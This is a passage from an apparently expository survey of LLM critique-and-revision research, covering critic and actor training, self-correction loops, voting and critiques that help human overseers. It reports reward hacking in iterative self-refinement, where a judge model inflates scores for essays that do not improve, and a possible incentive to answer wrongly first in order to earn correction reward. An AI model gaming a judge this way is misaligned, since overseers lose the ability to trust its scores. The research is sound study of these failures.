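A developer can compare a rating with the result of one trial revision, which in the example has a correlation of only 0.25 with the critique's true chance of success. A rating with a corrected correlation of 0.4 would predict a single critique's chance of success better than running the actor once, and would usually cost less. In training, though, a rater's consistent mistakes would do more harm than random variation in the actor's revisions, because the mistakes don't average out.

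## How much depends on the model that revises?

A critique improves an answer only if the actor uses it well, so a true and clear critique can still fail. Earlier results also suggested that a critique's effect depends on the actor. RCO's critiques helped weak actors far more than strong ones, and Kim and colleagues' critic helped an actor most when the critic had trained on that actor's own revisions. Experiments with nearly perfect feedback show that actors can leave much of it unused.

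### Why correct critiques go unused

The actor may treat a critique as an order to change its answer rather than as evidence that the answer may be wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) tested a chemistry model by telling it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers but fixed only about 6% of its wrong ones. With an actor like this, false alarms do a lot of harm, and even correctly flagging a wrong answer helps little because the actor changes it without finding the error.

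The actor may also lack the ability to follow the critique. In *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B solved none of the puzzles at any level of feedback. GPT-5-Thinking solved 68% with one prompt style when the feedback included suggestions, but with another prompt style its success rate fell steadily as the feedback became more informative.

Some revising models can fix a fault they are shown but not the whole answer. *Seeing Is Not Planning* (2026) gave models images of a fault in their plan for a puzzle. The first revision removed that fault in 175 of 417 cases, compared with 70 when the model started again. But 132 of those 175 revisions failed somewhere else, leaving 43 working plans.

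Finally, the actor may return to its first answer. Language models tend to repeat text they have just read, and the actor usually reads its failed attempt before revising. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured this effect in six small models that call software tools. Adding a failed call and its error message to the transcript made all six more likely to repeat that exact call. The call was never their first choice before it was added, but it was in 19% of cases afterwards. Most of the effect came from the call itself, and the error message was too weak to counteract it.

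### Feedback Friction

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the critic's weaknesses so that any remaining failures would come mainly from the actor. When an actor gave a wrong answer, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback after reading the correct answer, the actor's earlier attempts and, for some tasks, a full solution. A filter replaced the final answer with "[masked]". The actor then tried again, for up to ten rounds. Only wrong answers went back for revision, so accuracy could not fall.

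In one of their examples, a man with 58 golf balls loses 23 and then 2 more. The actor correctly subtracts 23 to get 35, but then subtracts the 2 from 58 and answers 56. The feedback is to subtract the 2 from 35, and the revised answer is 33.

The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, trivia, exam questions, graduate-level science, and five-digit multiplication in base 10 and base 16. The actors were Llama 3.3, two versions of Llama 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking.

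With detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems. That was 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But progress slowed after two to four rounds, and every revising model fell short of the accuracy it would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best were 15% to 25% short on AIME, or about five to seven problems, and 3% to 8% short on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

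The GPQA gap is smaller but more surprising. Each question has four answer options, so an actor that tried each option in turn would have got every question right by its fourth attempt. Instead, actors often kept choosing the same one or two options after learning that those were wrong.

#### What the remaining errors were

Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the questions that Claude still got wrong after ten rounds. Its labels matched human annotators' labels 96% of the time.

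| Task | Actor | Did not use the feedback | Poor feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | With extended thinking | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Claude 3.7 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | With extended thinking | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | Claude 3.7 | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | With extended thinking | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| MMLU Pro | Claude 3.7 | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
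| MMLU Pro | With extended thinking | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |

The first category is called "feedback resistance", but a transcript doesn't show whether an actor resisted the feedback or was unable to find a better answer. In base-16 multiplication, the feedback supplied the intermediate products and left out only the final sum, yet no actor got more than 20% right after ten rounds. That looks more like a lack of ability than resistance.

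Some resistance to feedback may also be justified. One of the paper's examples asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout answered wheat, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug, and kept that answer after the feedback. The answer key listed a different crop, but accounts of the Green Revolution usually begin with Borlaug's wheat in Mexico. The feedback couldn't name the expected crop, so it contained only advice to review the historical timeline. Such a hint can help an actor rethink its reasoning but can't supply a fact it doesn't know.

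#### Causes and remedies

Jiang and colleagues looked for causes of this resistance and ruled out several. Actors were not consistently more resistant on familiar subjects, with familiarity measured by views of the relevant Wikipedia pages. The number of reasoning steps made little difference, and different actors got stuck on different questions.

One measure of an actor's confidence, the average probability it gave to the words of its first answer, did not predict how much it would improve. Jiang and colleagues did find a link with another measure, semantic entropy, which is how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ. Actors whose answers varied little were harder to correct. More than 95% of the time, the actors also said that they understood the feedback and were willing to change their minds, so asking an actor whether it accepts a critique is a poor test of whether it will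 use it.

The researchers also tried making the actors' answers more varied. Increasing the randomness of the output each round barely helped. They got better results by sampling 25 answers, discarding any the actor had already given, and picking one of the rest at random. Accuracy rose but still fell short of the target. On a four-option question, this method can fail for ten rounds only if, in most of those rounds, all 25 samples repeat rejected options.

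All five actors came out between December 2024 and April 2025, and much stronger models have since replaced them. The 2026 experiments described here used other designs, so they don't show how large the gap would be for current models.

### When user feedback works well

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) got a more encouraging result in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They collected 1,000 complaints and corrections from real conversations with chatbots and had two models revise the answers with and without the user's feedback. Feedback raised the share of issues resolved from 70% to 89% with Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, and from 26% to 53% with Qwen3-8B.

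These figures are approximate. Gemini 3.1 Pro decided whether each revision had resolved the issue, and on a sample of the real conversations its agreement with a human annotator was weak, with a kappa of 0.24 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also ran a cleaner test by planting four kinds of error, one at a time, in 500 good answers, for example by naming the wrong software library. There the kappa was 0.81, and these were the shares of errors fixed:

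| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| There is an error | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What the error is | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

(The two middle rows come from a smaller sample.)

Both studies can be right because they measured different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues measured how much feedback adds to a revision, and the actors in *Feedback Friction* also did well by that measure. Jiang and colleagues measured how far actors fall short of using feedback perfectly. The models in the user study fell short too, leaving 11% and 47% of the real issues unresolved.

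The user study's task was also easier. Users could say exactly what they wanted, whereas Jiang and colleagues hid the answer. A revision in the user study had to deal with only one issue, while in *Feedback Friction* the final answer had to be right. In *Seeing Is Not Planning*, 175 revisions would meet the first standard, but only 43 would meet the second. The user study's models were also revising answers that other models had written, so they were not necessarily prone to the same errors. Jiang and colleagues' actors revised their own answers, and after each round, only the questions they had repeatedly failed remained.

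The larger model, Gemini, made better use of feedback than Qwen did. As a share of the real issues that remained without feedback, Gemini's gain was 19 out of 30, or 63%, and Qwen's was 27 out of 74, or 36%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues conclude that the smaller model benefits more from feedback. Qwen did gain more percentage points, but it also had more left to fix.

### Training the actor to use critiques

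If actors make poor use of good critiques, a developer can train them to use critiques better. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Lighthouse of Language* with a method called Critique-Guided Improvement (CGI). Their agents shop online, carry out simulated science experiments and craft items in a text version of Minecraft. At each step the actor proposes five actions, the critic comments on each, and the actor then chooses what to do. The critic, based on Llama-3-8B, learned by imitating critiques that GPT-4 wrote with access to an expert's solution.

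Yang and colleagues first tested the critic with two versions of a Llama-3-8B actor. The scores are averages over the three environments, out of 100.

| Critic | Untrained actor | Actor trained on expert examples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7 | 51.7 |
| The actor itself | 10.2 | 34.1 |
| GPT-4o | 32.3 | 54.0 |
| Trained critic | 61.4 | 62.2 |

The trained critic added 49 points for the untrained actor but fewer than 11 for the trained one. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that ordinary fine-tuning makes an actor worse at using critiques. The gap may also arise because the critic supplied most of the knowledge. Its critiques suggest better actions, so two actors that followed them closely would reach similar scores regardless of what they already knew, and the one that started lower would gain more.

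A later test supports the first explanation. The actor practised with the critic's help, and Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned a fresh copy on its successful runs, including examples of critiques and the actions that followed them. After one round, the new actor scored 68.5 with the critic's help. A copy trained without the critique examples scored 50.4, 11 points below the untrained actor with the same critic. Training on successes alone apparently weakened the actor's ability to follow advice. After three rounds of the full method, the score reached 74.2.

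#### ECHO: training the actor and critic together

CGI's critic stays the same while the actor changes, so its advice may become outdated. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *No More Stale Feedback*, introduced ECHO, which updates both models at every step. The actor attempts a task and receives a score, *s*₀, from 0 to 1. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques. The actor then makes a new attempt with each critique, and GRPO trains the actor on the new scores. The critic's reward for a critique that leads to a score of *s*₁ is

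ln[(1.1 − *s*₀) / (1.1 − *s*₁)]

Improving a score from 0.10 to 0.15 earns a reward of about 0.05, while improving it from 0.90 to 0.95 earns about 0.29. This encourages the critic to find the last small faults in a good attempt. GRPO cancels the effect of *s*₀ because all eight critiques share it, so the incentive comes from the reward rising more steeply as *s*₁ approaches 1. The formula makes no difference in tasks that the actor either passes or fails, since GRPO rescales the two possible rewards.

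Li and colleagues tested ECHO on shopping (WebShop), household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and questions that require searching for information (DeepSearch). These are the scores with Qwen3-4B as both actor and critic:

| What was trained | WebShop | ALFWorld | SciWorld | DeepSearch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.1 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 20.3 | 7.8 |
| Critic only (RCO) | 35.6 | 3.0 | 16.5 | 25.8 | 20.2 |
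| Actor only, no critic | 82.4 | 87.5 | 79.1 | 33.3 | 70.6 |
| Actor, with a frozen critic | 83.6 | 85.8 | 68.6 | 40.3 | 69.5 |
| Actor and critic (ECHO) | 90.0 | 91.3 | 82.9 | 47.3 | 77.9 |

Here, training only the actor raised the average by 63 points, far more than the 12 points gained by training only the critic. The untrained actor could hardly do the household tasks, so even good advice would have helped it little.

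The results with a frozen critic are weaker evidence that critics go stale. Li and colleagues apparently froze the critic at the start, before any training, so the eight-point difference from ECHO may only show that a trained critic is better than an untrained one. Freezing the critic halfway through training would be a better test.

Li and colleagues also checked whether the critiques did more than give the actor another attempt. At three stages of training, they compared eight attempts with critiques against eight without. Late in training, attempts with critiques scored on average 7.5 points above the first attempt on WebShop and 3.8 above it on SciWorld, while fresh attempts without critiques gained 0.2 and 0.3, respectively. The critic had an advantage, however, because it saw the first attempt's official score.

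This comparison averages the eight attempts, and without a critique there is no reason for that average to improve. Resampling helps when a checker can pick out a success. In *Seeing Is Not Planning*, where a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, fresh attempts solved 40.6% of the puzzles and attempts with visual feedback solved 39.1% for the same number of tokens. That difference is well within chance. A developer who has a checker available during use may therefore do as well by letting the actor try again.

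ECHO's actor also learned to follow advice. Excluding unclear cases, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that new attempts addressed the critic's point about 75% of the time early in training and at least 90% later. The critiques became more specific over the same period, so the increase may come from changes in both models. ECHO gives the actor only the task and the critique, not the failed attempt, so the actor doesn't see the text that the models in *Feedback That Backfires* tended to copy.

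### What a low reward means

A refinement-based reward measures the critic and the actor together, so a low reward may reflect a good critique that the actor failed to use. Let *a* be the chance that the actor follows a critique, *s* the chance of a right answer if it does, and *b* the chance if it doesn't. The critique's average reward is then

*a* × *s* + (1 − *a*) × *b*

Suppose *s* is 0.8 and *b* is 0.2. The average reward is 0.74 if the actor follows the good critique 90% of the time, and 0.26 if it follows it 10% of the time. A critique with no effect would average 0.20, so the good critique's advantage shrinks from 0.54 to 0.06, while the random variation in its reward stays the same. Detecting the smaller advantage with the same certainty would take about 81 times as many revisions.

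GRPO compares critiques of the same answer, which removes the effect of an actor that does equally badly with all of them. But it can't restore the difference in reward between good and bad critiques if the actor is too weak to use the good ones. When the actor fails whatever the critique, as Llama 3.1 8B does on the puzzles, every critique earns the same reward, so the critic learns nothing from it.

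Without a checker, the reward also depends on whether the judge model detects the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash fixed only when given feedback. When Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the corrected revision with one written without feedback, which still contained the error, it preferred the correct one only 54.6% of the time, counting ties as failures. Yet the same judge almost always preferred an original answer to a copy with a planted error. Once both answers had been rewritten, it apparently overlooked the error and favoured changes in style. A critic trained with such a judge could be rewarded as much for suggesting stylistic changes as for finding an error the actor would have missed.

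To find out whether the critic or the actor is the problem, a developer can give the actor critiques written with access to the solution, as Jiang and colleagues did. If the actor succeeds with those critiques but not with the critic's, the critic has room to improve. In Akyürek and colleagues' sorting task, for example, exact descriptions of the errors helped GPT-3 much more than the trained critic's feedback did. If the actor fails even with the informed critiques, as in base-16 multiplication, further training of the critic will achieve little until the developer trains or replaces the actor.

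## What happens when models critique and revise repeatedly?

A model can criticise its own answer, revise it, and repeat the process any number of times. Whether this self-critique loop helps depends on the same fix and break rates as a single revision.

### The long-run limit

Let *f* be the fix rate, *b* the break rate and *p* the accuracy before a round. By the formula for a single revision, accuracy after the round is

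*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*f* = *f* + (1 − *f* − *b*)*p*

If the rates stay constant, accuracy stops changing when this equals *p*, which happens at

*p*\* = *f* / (*f* + *b*)

Each round multiplies the distance from this limit by 1 − *f* − *b*. For critic A, with a fix rate of 0.25 and a break rate of 0.05, the limit is 0.83. For critic B, with rates of 0.40 and 0.20, it is 0.67. An actor that starts with an accuracy of 0.60 would progress as follows:

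| Rounds | With critic A | With critic B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| Limit | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The starting accuracy doesn't affect the limit, so an actor that starts at 95% would fall to 83% with critic A. The limit is also the accuracy at which a single revision stops helping. At critic B's limit, about 13 in 100 answers change from right to wrong in each round and another 13 change from wrong to right, so accuracy stays the same while the answers keep changing.

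Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this limit and tested it on eight models and eight datasets. They measured the two rates in one round and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds, and the predictions were close. With a small Llama model, accuracy reached the same level whether the loop started with all correct answers or all wrong ones. But the loop showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again, so every round was nearly the same task.

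### Why the rates change

The fix rate falls in most loops because the actor fixes the easy errors first. Suppose an actor has 40 wrong answers, and in each round it has a 50% chance of fixing each of 20 of them and no chance of fixing the others. Its fix rate is 0.25 in the first round, 0.17 in the second and 0.10 in the third. If it never breaks a right answer, the formula predicts that all 40 will eventually be right, but only 20 ever will be. This would explain why the actors in *Feedback Friction* levelled off after a few rounds, and why the gains from CTRL's critiques shrank.

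Strong models' errors may be harder to fix even before the first revision. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), a DeepSeek model stopped improving after one round, with a correction rate of 20%. GPT-3.5 and Claude kept improving through the third round and reached 68% and 61%. Calculation slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. A model can often find a slip by checking its arithmetic, but if it set up the problem wrongly, it has to redo the solution.

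A model that revises repeatedly can also return to an earlier answer. *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (2026) had models fix programs repeatedly. The experiment stopped when a program appeared a second time, because a model that always chooses its most probable output will then keep returning to that program. Cycles were longer when the model could fix only one bug at a time. The paper suggests that a model often encodes just one of many correct ways to write a program, and so may "fix" a correct program that is written differently.

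### Knowing when to stop

Most loops stop when the critic approves an answer, so the result depends heavily on discrimination. Suppose a critic flags 80% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones. The actor fixes 30% of the flagged wrong answers and breaks 20% of the flagged right ones. Let *R* be the chance that the loop ends with a right answer if the current answer is right, and *W* the same chance if it is wrong. Then

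*R* = 0.9 + 0.1 × (0.8*R* + 0.2*W*)

*W* = 0.8 × (0.3*R* + 0.7*W*)

which gives *R* = 0.99 and *W* = 0.54. An actor that starts at 60% accuracy finishes at 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.54, or 81%. If the critic tossed a coin instead, the same actor would finish at 60%, where it began.

Most of the remaining errors in this example are wrong answers that the critic approved, because the loop does not recheck answers once they are approved. *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026) measured such errors in a loop that writes and revises logic programs. Revision raised average accuracy from 54.6% to 78.0%, but more than a third of the outputs that DeepSeek V3 approved were wrong.

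*Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) points out that even a correct verdict barely helps when the answer is an obscure fact the model never learned.

### Self-Refine and the missing answer key

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 criticise and revise their own answers for up to four rounds, with no extra training. Scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks, and most of the improvement came in the early rounds. In one task, the models had to write a sentence containing 20 to 30 given words, and their average score rose from 29.0 to 40.3, 46.7 and then 49.7 over three rounds.

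The average overstates the method's effect because it mixes different kinds of score. GPT-4's dialogue score rose from 25.4 to 74.6, but the before and after scores add up to 100 for all three models, so they appear to be the two sides of one comparison. GPT-4's revised replies won about three in four comparisons, which is a good result but doesn't mean that their quality tripled.

Repeated critique and revision raised math scores by at most 0.2 points. In 94% of cases, ChatGPT's critique was that everything looked good, although only about 75% of its answers were right. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than five points.

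Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, showed how much repeated revision depends on that outside source. They asked chat models to review and revise their answers to arithmetic problems from GSM8K and questions from CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. In one version, the model decided whether to change its answer. In the other, the researchers used an answer key to stop the loop as soon as the answer was right.

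| Model and test | First answer | One round, no key | Two rounds, no key | Up to two rounds, with key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The answer key reduces the break rate to zero, but it also lets a model raise its accuracy by guessing. CommonSenseQA has five options, so a model that picked at random from those it hadn't tried would fix half its errors in two rounds. Guessing this way would bring GPT-3.5 to 87.9%, close to the accuracy it achieved by reviewing its answers.

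GPT-4's results on GSM8K also show how little a strong actor can gain. It answered 191 of 200 questions correctly at first and 183 after one round without the key. Reitich calculates that it must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and may have fixed anywhere from none to all of the nine it first got wrong. With the key, it fixed four of the nine.

Several early successes, including Reflexion's, relied on answer keys in this way. Someone who has the answers doesn't need the model, so these results are weak evidence about self-critique in ordinary use. But programmers often have tests but no working program, and in that case a loop that stops when the tests pass is practical.

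Huang and colleagues found another problem with Self-Refine's results on a task where the model writes a sentence using given words. The instructions for feedback explained the task more clearly than the instructions for the first answer did, and much of the reported gain came from this difference. When the researchers improved the instructions for the first answer, first answers scored 81.8%, and Self-Refine's revisions lowered the score to 75.1%.

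### When the judge's scores rise and the essays don't improve

Without an answer key, a developer may let a loop of critique and revision run for as long as a judge model's scores keep rising. Pan, He and colleagues tested whether people would agree with those scores in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). Reward hacking means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It usually happens during training, but the parameters of the models in this study never changed.

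The researchers started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model acted as the judge and another as the author. The judge scored each essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the two copies repeated this for five rounds. The judge and the author could each see either one or three earlier rounds, which made four combinations and 92 sequences of essays per model.

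Pan and colleagues hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays by the same criteria. Three people scored each essay, and nobody saw two versions of the same one. Another copy of the model also scored every essay without seeing the conversation.

With GPT-3.5, the judge agreed with the human raters at first but later scored the rewritten essays much higher than the raters did. Human scores fell in the last round while the judge's stayed high. Both sets of scores kept rising only for grammar. The copy of the judge that hadn't seen the conversation stayed close to the human scores, so the inflation came from the critique-and-revision loop and not just from using a model as a judge.

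The gap was clear when the judge and the author saw the same number of earlier rounds, and it was wider with three rounds than with one. It was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers of rounds. Pan and colleagues suspect that two copies of a model with the same context misread the criteria in the same way, so the author makes changes that only the judge rates as improvements.

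GPT-4 also inflated its scores, but less, and human scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. Both models are old now, so the study doesn't show how much a current model would inflate its scores. But it does suggest an easy safeguard, which is to have a fresh copy of the judge, without the history, decide whether the latest version is better.

### Training a model to correct itself

If untrained models are bad at correcting themselves, a developer can train them to do it. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for this called SCoRe. The model attempts a problem, reads an instruction saying that its solution might contain an error, and tries again. It doesn't write a separate critique, and nobody tells it whether the first answer was right.

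Simpler kinds of training failed. Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections taught Gemini 1.5 Flash to make few changes or none. The model also learned to correct the errors in the training examples better than the new errors it made itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning on both attempts had a similar result, because a model can earn full reward by getting the first answer right and then repeating it.

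SCoRe therefore trains in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer, and a strong KL penalty keeps the first answer close to what the original model would have written. The model can then increase its reward only by revising better. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α times the change in score from the first answer to the second, with α ideally above 1.

As with ReCrit, the model might get more reward by answering wrong first and then correcting itself, since a correction earns 1 + α in total and two right answers earn only 2. If the model learned to do this, the effect on its first answers was small. First-attempt accuracy on MATH was 60.0% with SCoRe and 61.8% with training on single answers, a difference of nine problems out of 500.

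| Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Break rate | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.6% | 41.4% | 10% | 30% | 24% |
| After SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 86% |

The last three columns are calculated from the published shares of problems fixed and broken. Training raised the fix rate by about 50% and cut the break rate by more than 90%, so the model mainly learned to leave right answers alone. The limits assume that both rates stay constant across revisions, which is optimistic for SCoRe because Kumar and colleagues trained for only one revision and warn that later ones may be less effective.

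#### CriticGen

In *CriticGen*, Du, Zuo and colleagues (2026) used imitation to train one model as both critic and actor. A separate model first writes a list of criteria for the question and answer. For each criterion, CriticGen gives a score and a reason, suggests a specific change and rewrites the answer. In a test on reasoning problems, 73.2% of the rewritten answers were better than the originals, 20.1% were no different and 6.7% were worse.

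Training made less difference than those figures suggest, since the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model already improved 69.5% of answers and made 10.8% worse before training. An untrained 32-billion-parameter model made only 4.3% worse. The suggestions and reasons did seem to matter. When Du and colleagues trained a smaller version of CriticGen without the suggestions, the share of answers it improved fell from 73.5% to 61.6%, and to 60.5% without the reasons.

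GPT-5 compared the two answers on one criterion at a time, so these percentages aren't fix and break rates. A rewrite could count as better for being clearer even if it introduced a wrong result. CriticGen may also have had an advantage because GPT-5 wrote its training examples. CriticGen rewrites each answer only once, so the test doesn't show what repeated rewriting would do.

### Self-critique in newer models

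Newer models can correct themselves without an answer key on some tasks. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) let five models revise their answers once. One task, SAT, was to find true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, which are hard to find but easy to check. Another used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a test of expert knowledge. The rates and limits below are derived from the paper's published figures.

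| Model and task | Before | After | Fix rate | Break rate | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, SAT | 75.6% | 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, SAT | 78.6% | 92.7% | 68% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, HLE | 11.0% | 13.5% | 12% | 77% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, HLE | 13.5% | 20.0% | 17% | 63% | 22% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, HLE | 34.2% | 35.4% | 16% | 27% | 37% |

On SAT problems, which use logical formulas, the models could tell which of their answers were wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro raised its score from 97% to 100%. On HLE, DeepSeek abandoned 63% of its right answers but still gained overall because it had so few to begin with. Gemini's net gain on HLE was probably two questions, with 17 wrong answers corrected and 15 right answers lost. After one round, all three models were close to their limits on HLE, so more rounds would add very little if they kept correcting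 and losing answers at the same rates.

The same pattern appeared within BBEH, a collection of reasoning tasks. Revision tended to help more on tasks whose answers two other models judged easier to check. In the word game Codenames, which has no single right answer, Claude Haiku changed its clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell.

In a larger test with open models, *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* found that always accepting the revision lowered accuracy for 10 of 28 models on GSM8K and 20 of 28 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a reasoning model, started with 1,220 of 1,319 GSM8K answers right. It fixed 27% of its wrong answers and broke only 2.5% of its right ones, but it ended with four fewer right answers because it had far more right answers to break than wrong ones to fix.

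Some of the gains are also suspect. Llama-3.1-8B went from 17.4% to 43.0% on GSM8K, but 17.4% is very low for that model. The first prompt, or the program that extracted the answers, may have lowered the starting score, much as Self-Refine's original instructions did.

The paper also tested whether features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence, could predict when to revise. Following these predictions gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of 86.0% on BoolQ, compared with 80.8% with no revision and 72.3% with revision every time. But on a test of causal reasoning, the predictor kept a Qwen coding model's first answers when revising them would have gained almost 28 points. These results are exploratory because the predictor's test data may have overlapped with its training data for some models.

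#### Long answers with many requirements

Many real requests require a model to get more than one thing right. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems, including law and humanities essays, each with a checklist of about ten requirements. Models had five turns to improve each answer. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and finished at 31.3%, while DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1 points. When the researchers told the models which requirements they had missed, most of the large ones scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%.

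Lee and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding what to fix. That is probably right, but their feedback included the exact items the grader would check. The models may have improved because they received requirements they could not have found by reviewing their answers, however carefully. The strongest models tested were Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and more capable ones have since come out.

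### Is a loop better than a vote?

An initial answer and two rounds of critique and revision take five calls to the model. A developer could instead use those calls to generate five independent answers and choose the most common one. This majority vote needs no critic, and one bad answer can't affect the others.

Huang and colleagues compared a vote with a debate in which three copies of ChatGPT read and criticised one another's answers. When each method used nine responses, the debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and the vote scored 88.2%.

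*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026) made a broader comparison, using Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 exam questions from many subjects. It also estimated each method's computing time. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. Self-critique loops always did worse, even though they used more computing time. A majority vote reached 68.7% and a debate 70.0%. The best method, at 71.4%, collected answers from several copies of the model, used them all as input for new attempts, and then combined the results into one answer. So revision helped when the model had several independent answers to compare.

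Other studies found that loops did better than voting. In *CyberCorrect* (2026), Self-Refine scored 70.3% with an average of 3.8 calls, while a majority vote scored 67.5% with five. The number of calls is only a rough measure of compute, because the prompts in a loop get longer. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) also reports better results from successive refinement than from a parallel vote at equal compute, with open models including GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2. Its method also ends with a vote, taken among the answers from successive rounds.

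A developer can also combine revision with sampling several answers. *Learning to Refine* (2025) had models write a new answer after reading four of their own, and compared it with a majority vote on the same four. The new answer's advantage over the vote tended to be larger for models with at least 14 billion parameters. Kumar and colleagues tested their self-correcting model with a budget of 32 solutions per problem. A vote among 32 independent solutions raised accuracy by 7.4 points. Writing 16 solutions, revising each once and voting among the revisions raised it by 10.5 points.

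## Do these critics help people and weaker models oversee stronger ones?

In several experiments, critiques have helped people and weaker models judge answers more accurately. But those critics learned from human examples or preferences, or had no training as critics. The projects described above that trained critics on revisions measured how much the actor improved, but none tested whether an overseer who read the critiques made better decisions.

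The hope behind this work is that finding and explaining a flaw is easier than producing flawless work, so that even a critic weaker than the actor could catch the actor's errors. Such a critic has two different uses, helping the actor improve an answer and helping the overseer decide whether to accept one.

A refinement-based reward trains the critic only to help the actor improve its answers, not to help an overseer judge them. Suppose 60 of 100 answers are right and a critic objects to all 100. A capable actor might use the sound objections to fix 20 wrong answers and ignore the rest, which raises accuracy to 80% and gives the critic a high reward. But an overseer who can't check the objections has learned nothing about which of the original answers to trust. Conversely, if a critic points out a gap in a proof that nobody can close, the overseer learns something important but the critic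 gets no reward.

### Critiques that helped people find flaws

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) tested the second job directly in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. OpenAI's labelers wrote questions about one aspect of a passage, and models or people answered with a short summary. One question, for example, was about a story's setting. The model answered that it was a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that the answer should mention the setting is a video game. The revised answer was that the story is set in a medieval kingdom in Minecraft.

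The researchers trained the models to imitate human examples of answers, critiques and revisions. The models also learned to predict whether an answer had a flaw and whether a critique was helpful. Labelers then listed all the flaws they could find in a summary, alone or with eight model-written critiques, which they could adopt with a click. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but the number of serious ones rose too.

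| | Without critiques | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries in which labelers found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating of those summaries (out of 7) | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found in misleading summaries | 27% | 45% |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid (misleading summaries) | 73% | 71% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence. Labelers might have accepted whatever the model suggested, so Saunders and colleagues had some people write summaries with a deliberate, subtle flaw. These writers later checked whether other labelers had found the flaw and whether those labelers' other criticisms were valid. Labelers who saw the model's critiques found more of the planted flaws, and the share of valid criticisms hardly changed.

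The task was fairly easy, however: labelers needed ten minutes at most and could have found the flaws by reading the passage more carefully. The experiment shows that critiques make people more thorough, but not that they help people judge work they couldn't have assessed alone. In a later test, an early version of CriticGPT didn't significantly help OpenAI's contractors judge difficult programs under time pressure.

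#### Critiques and revisions at equal compute

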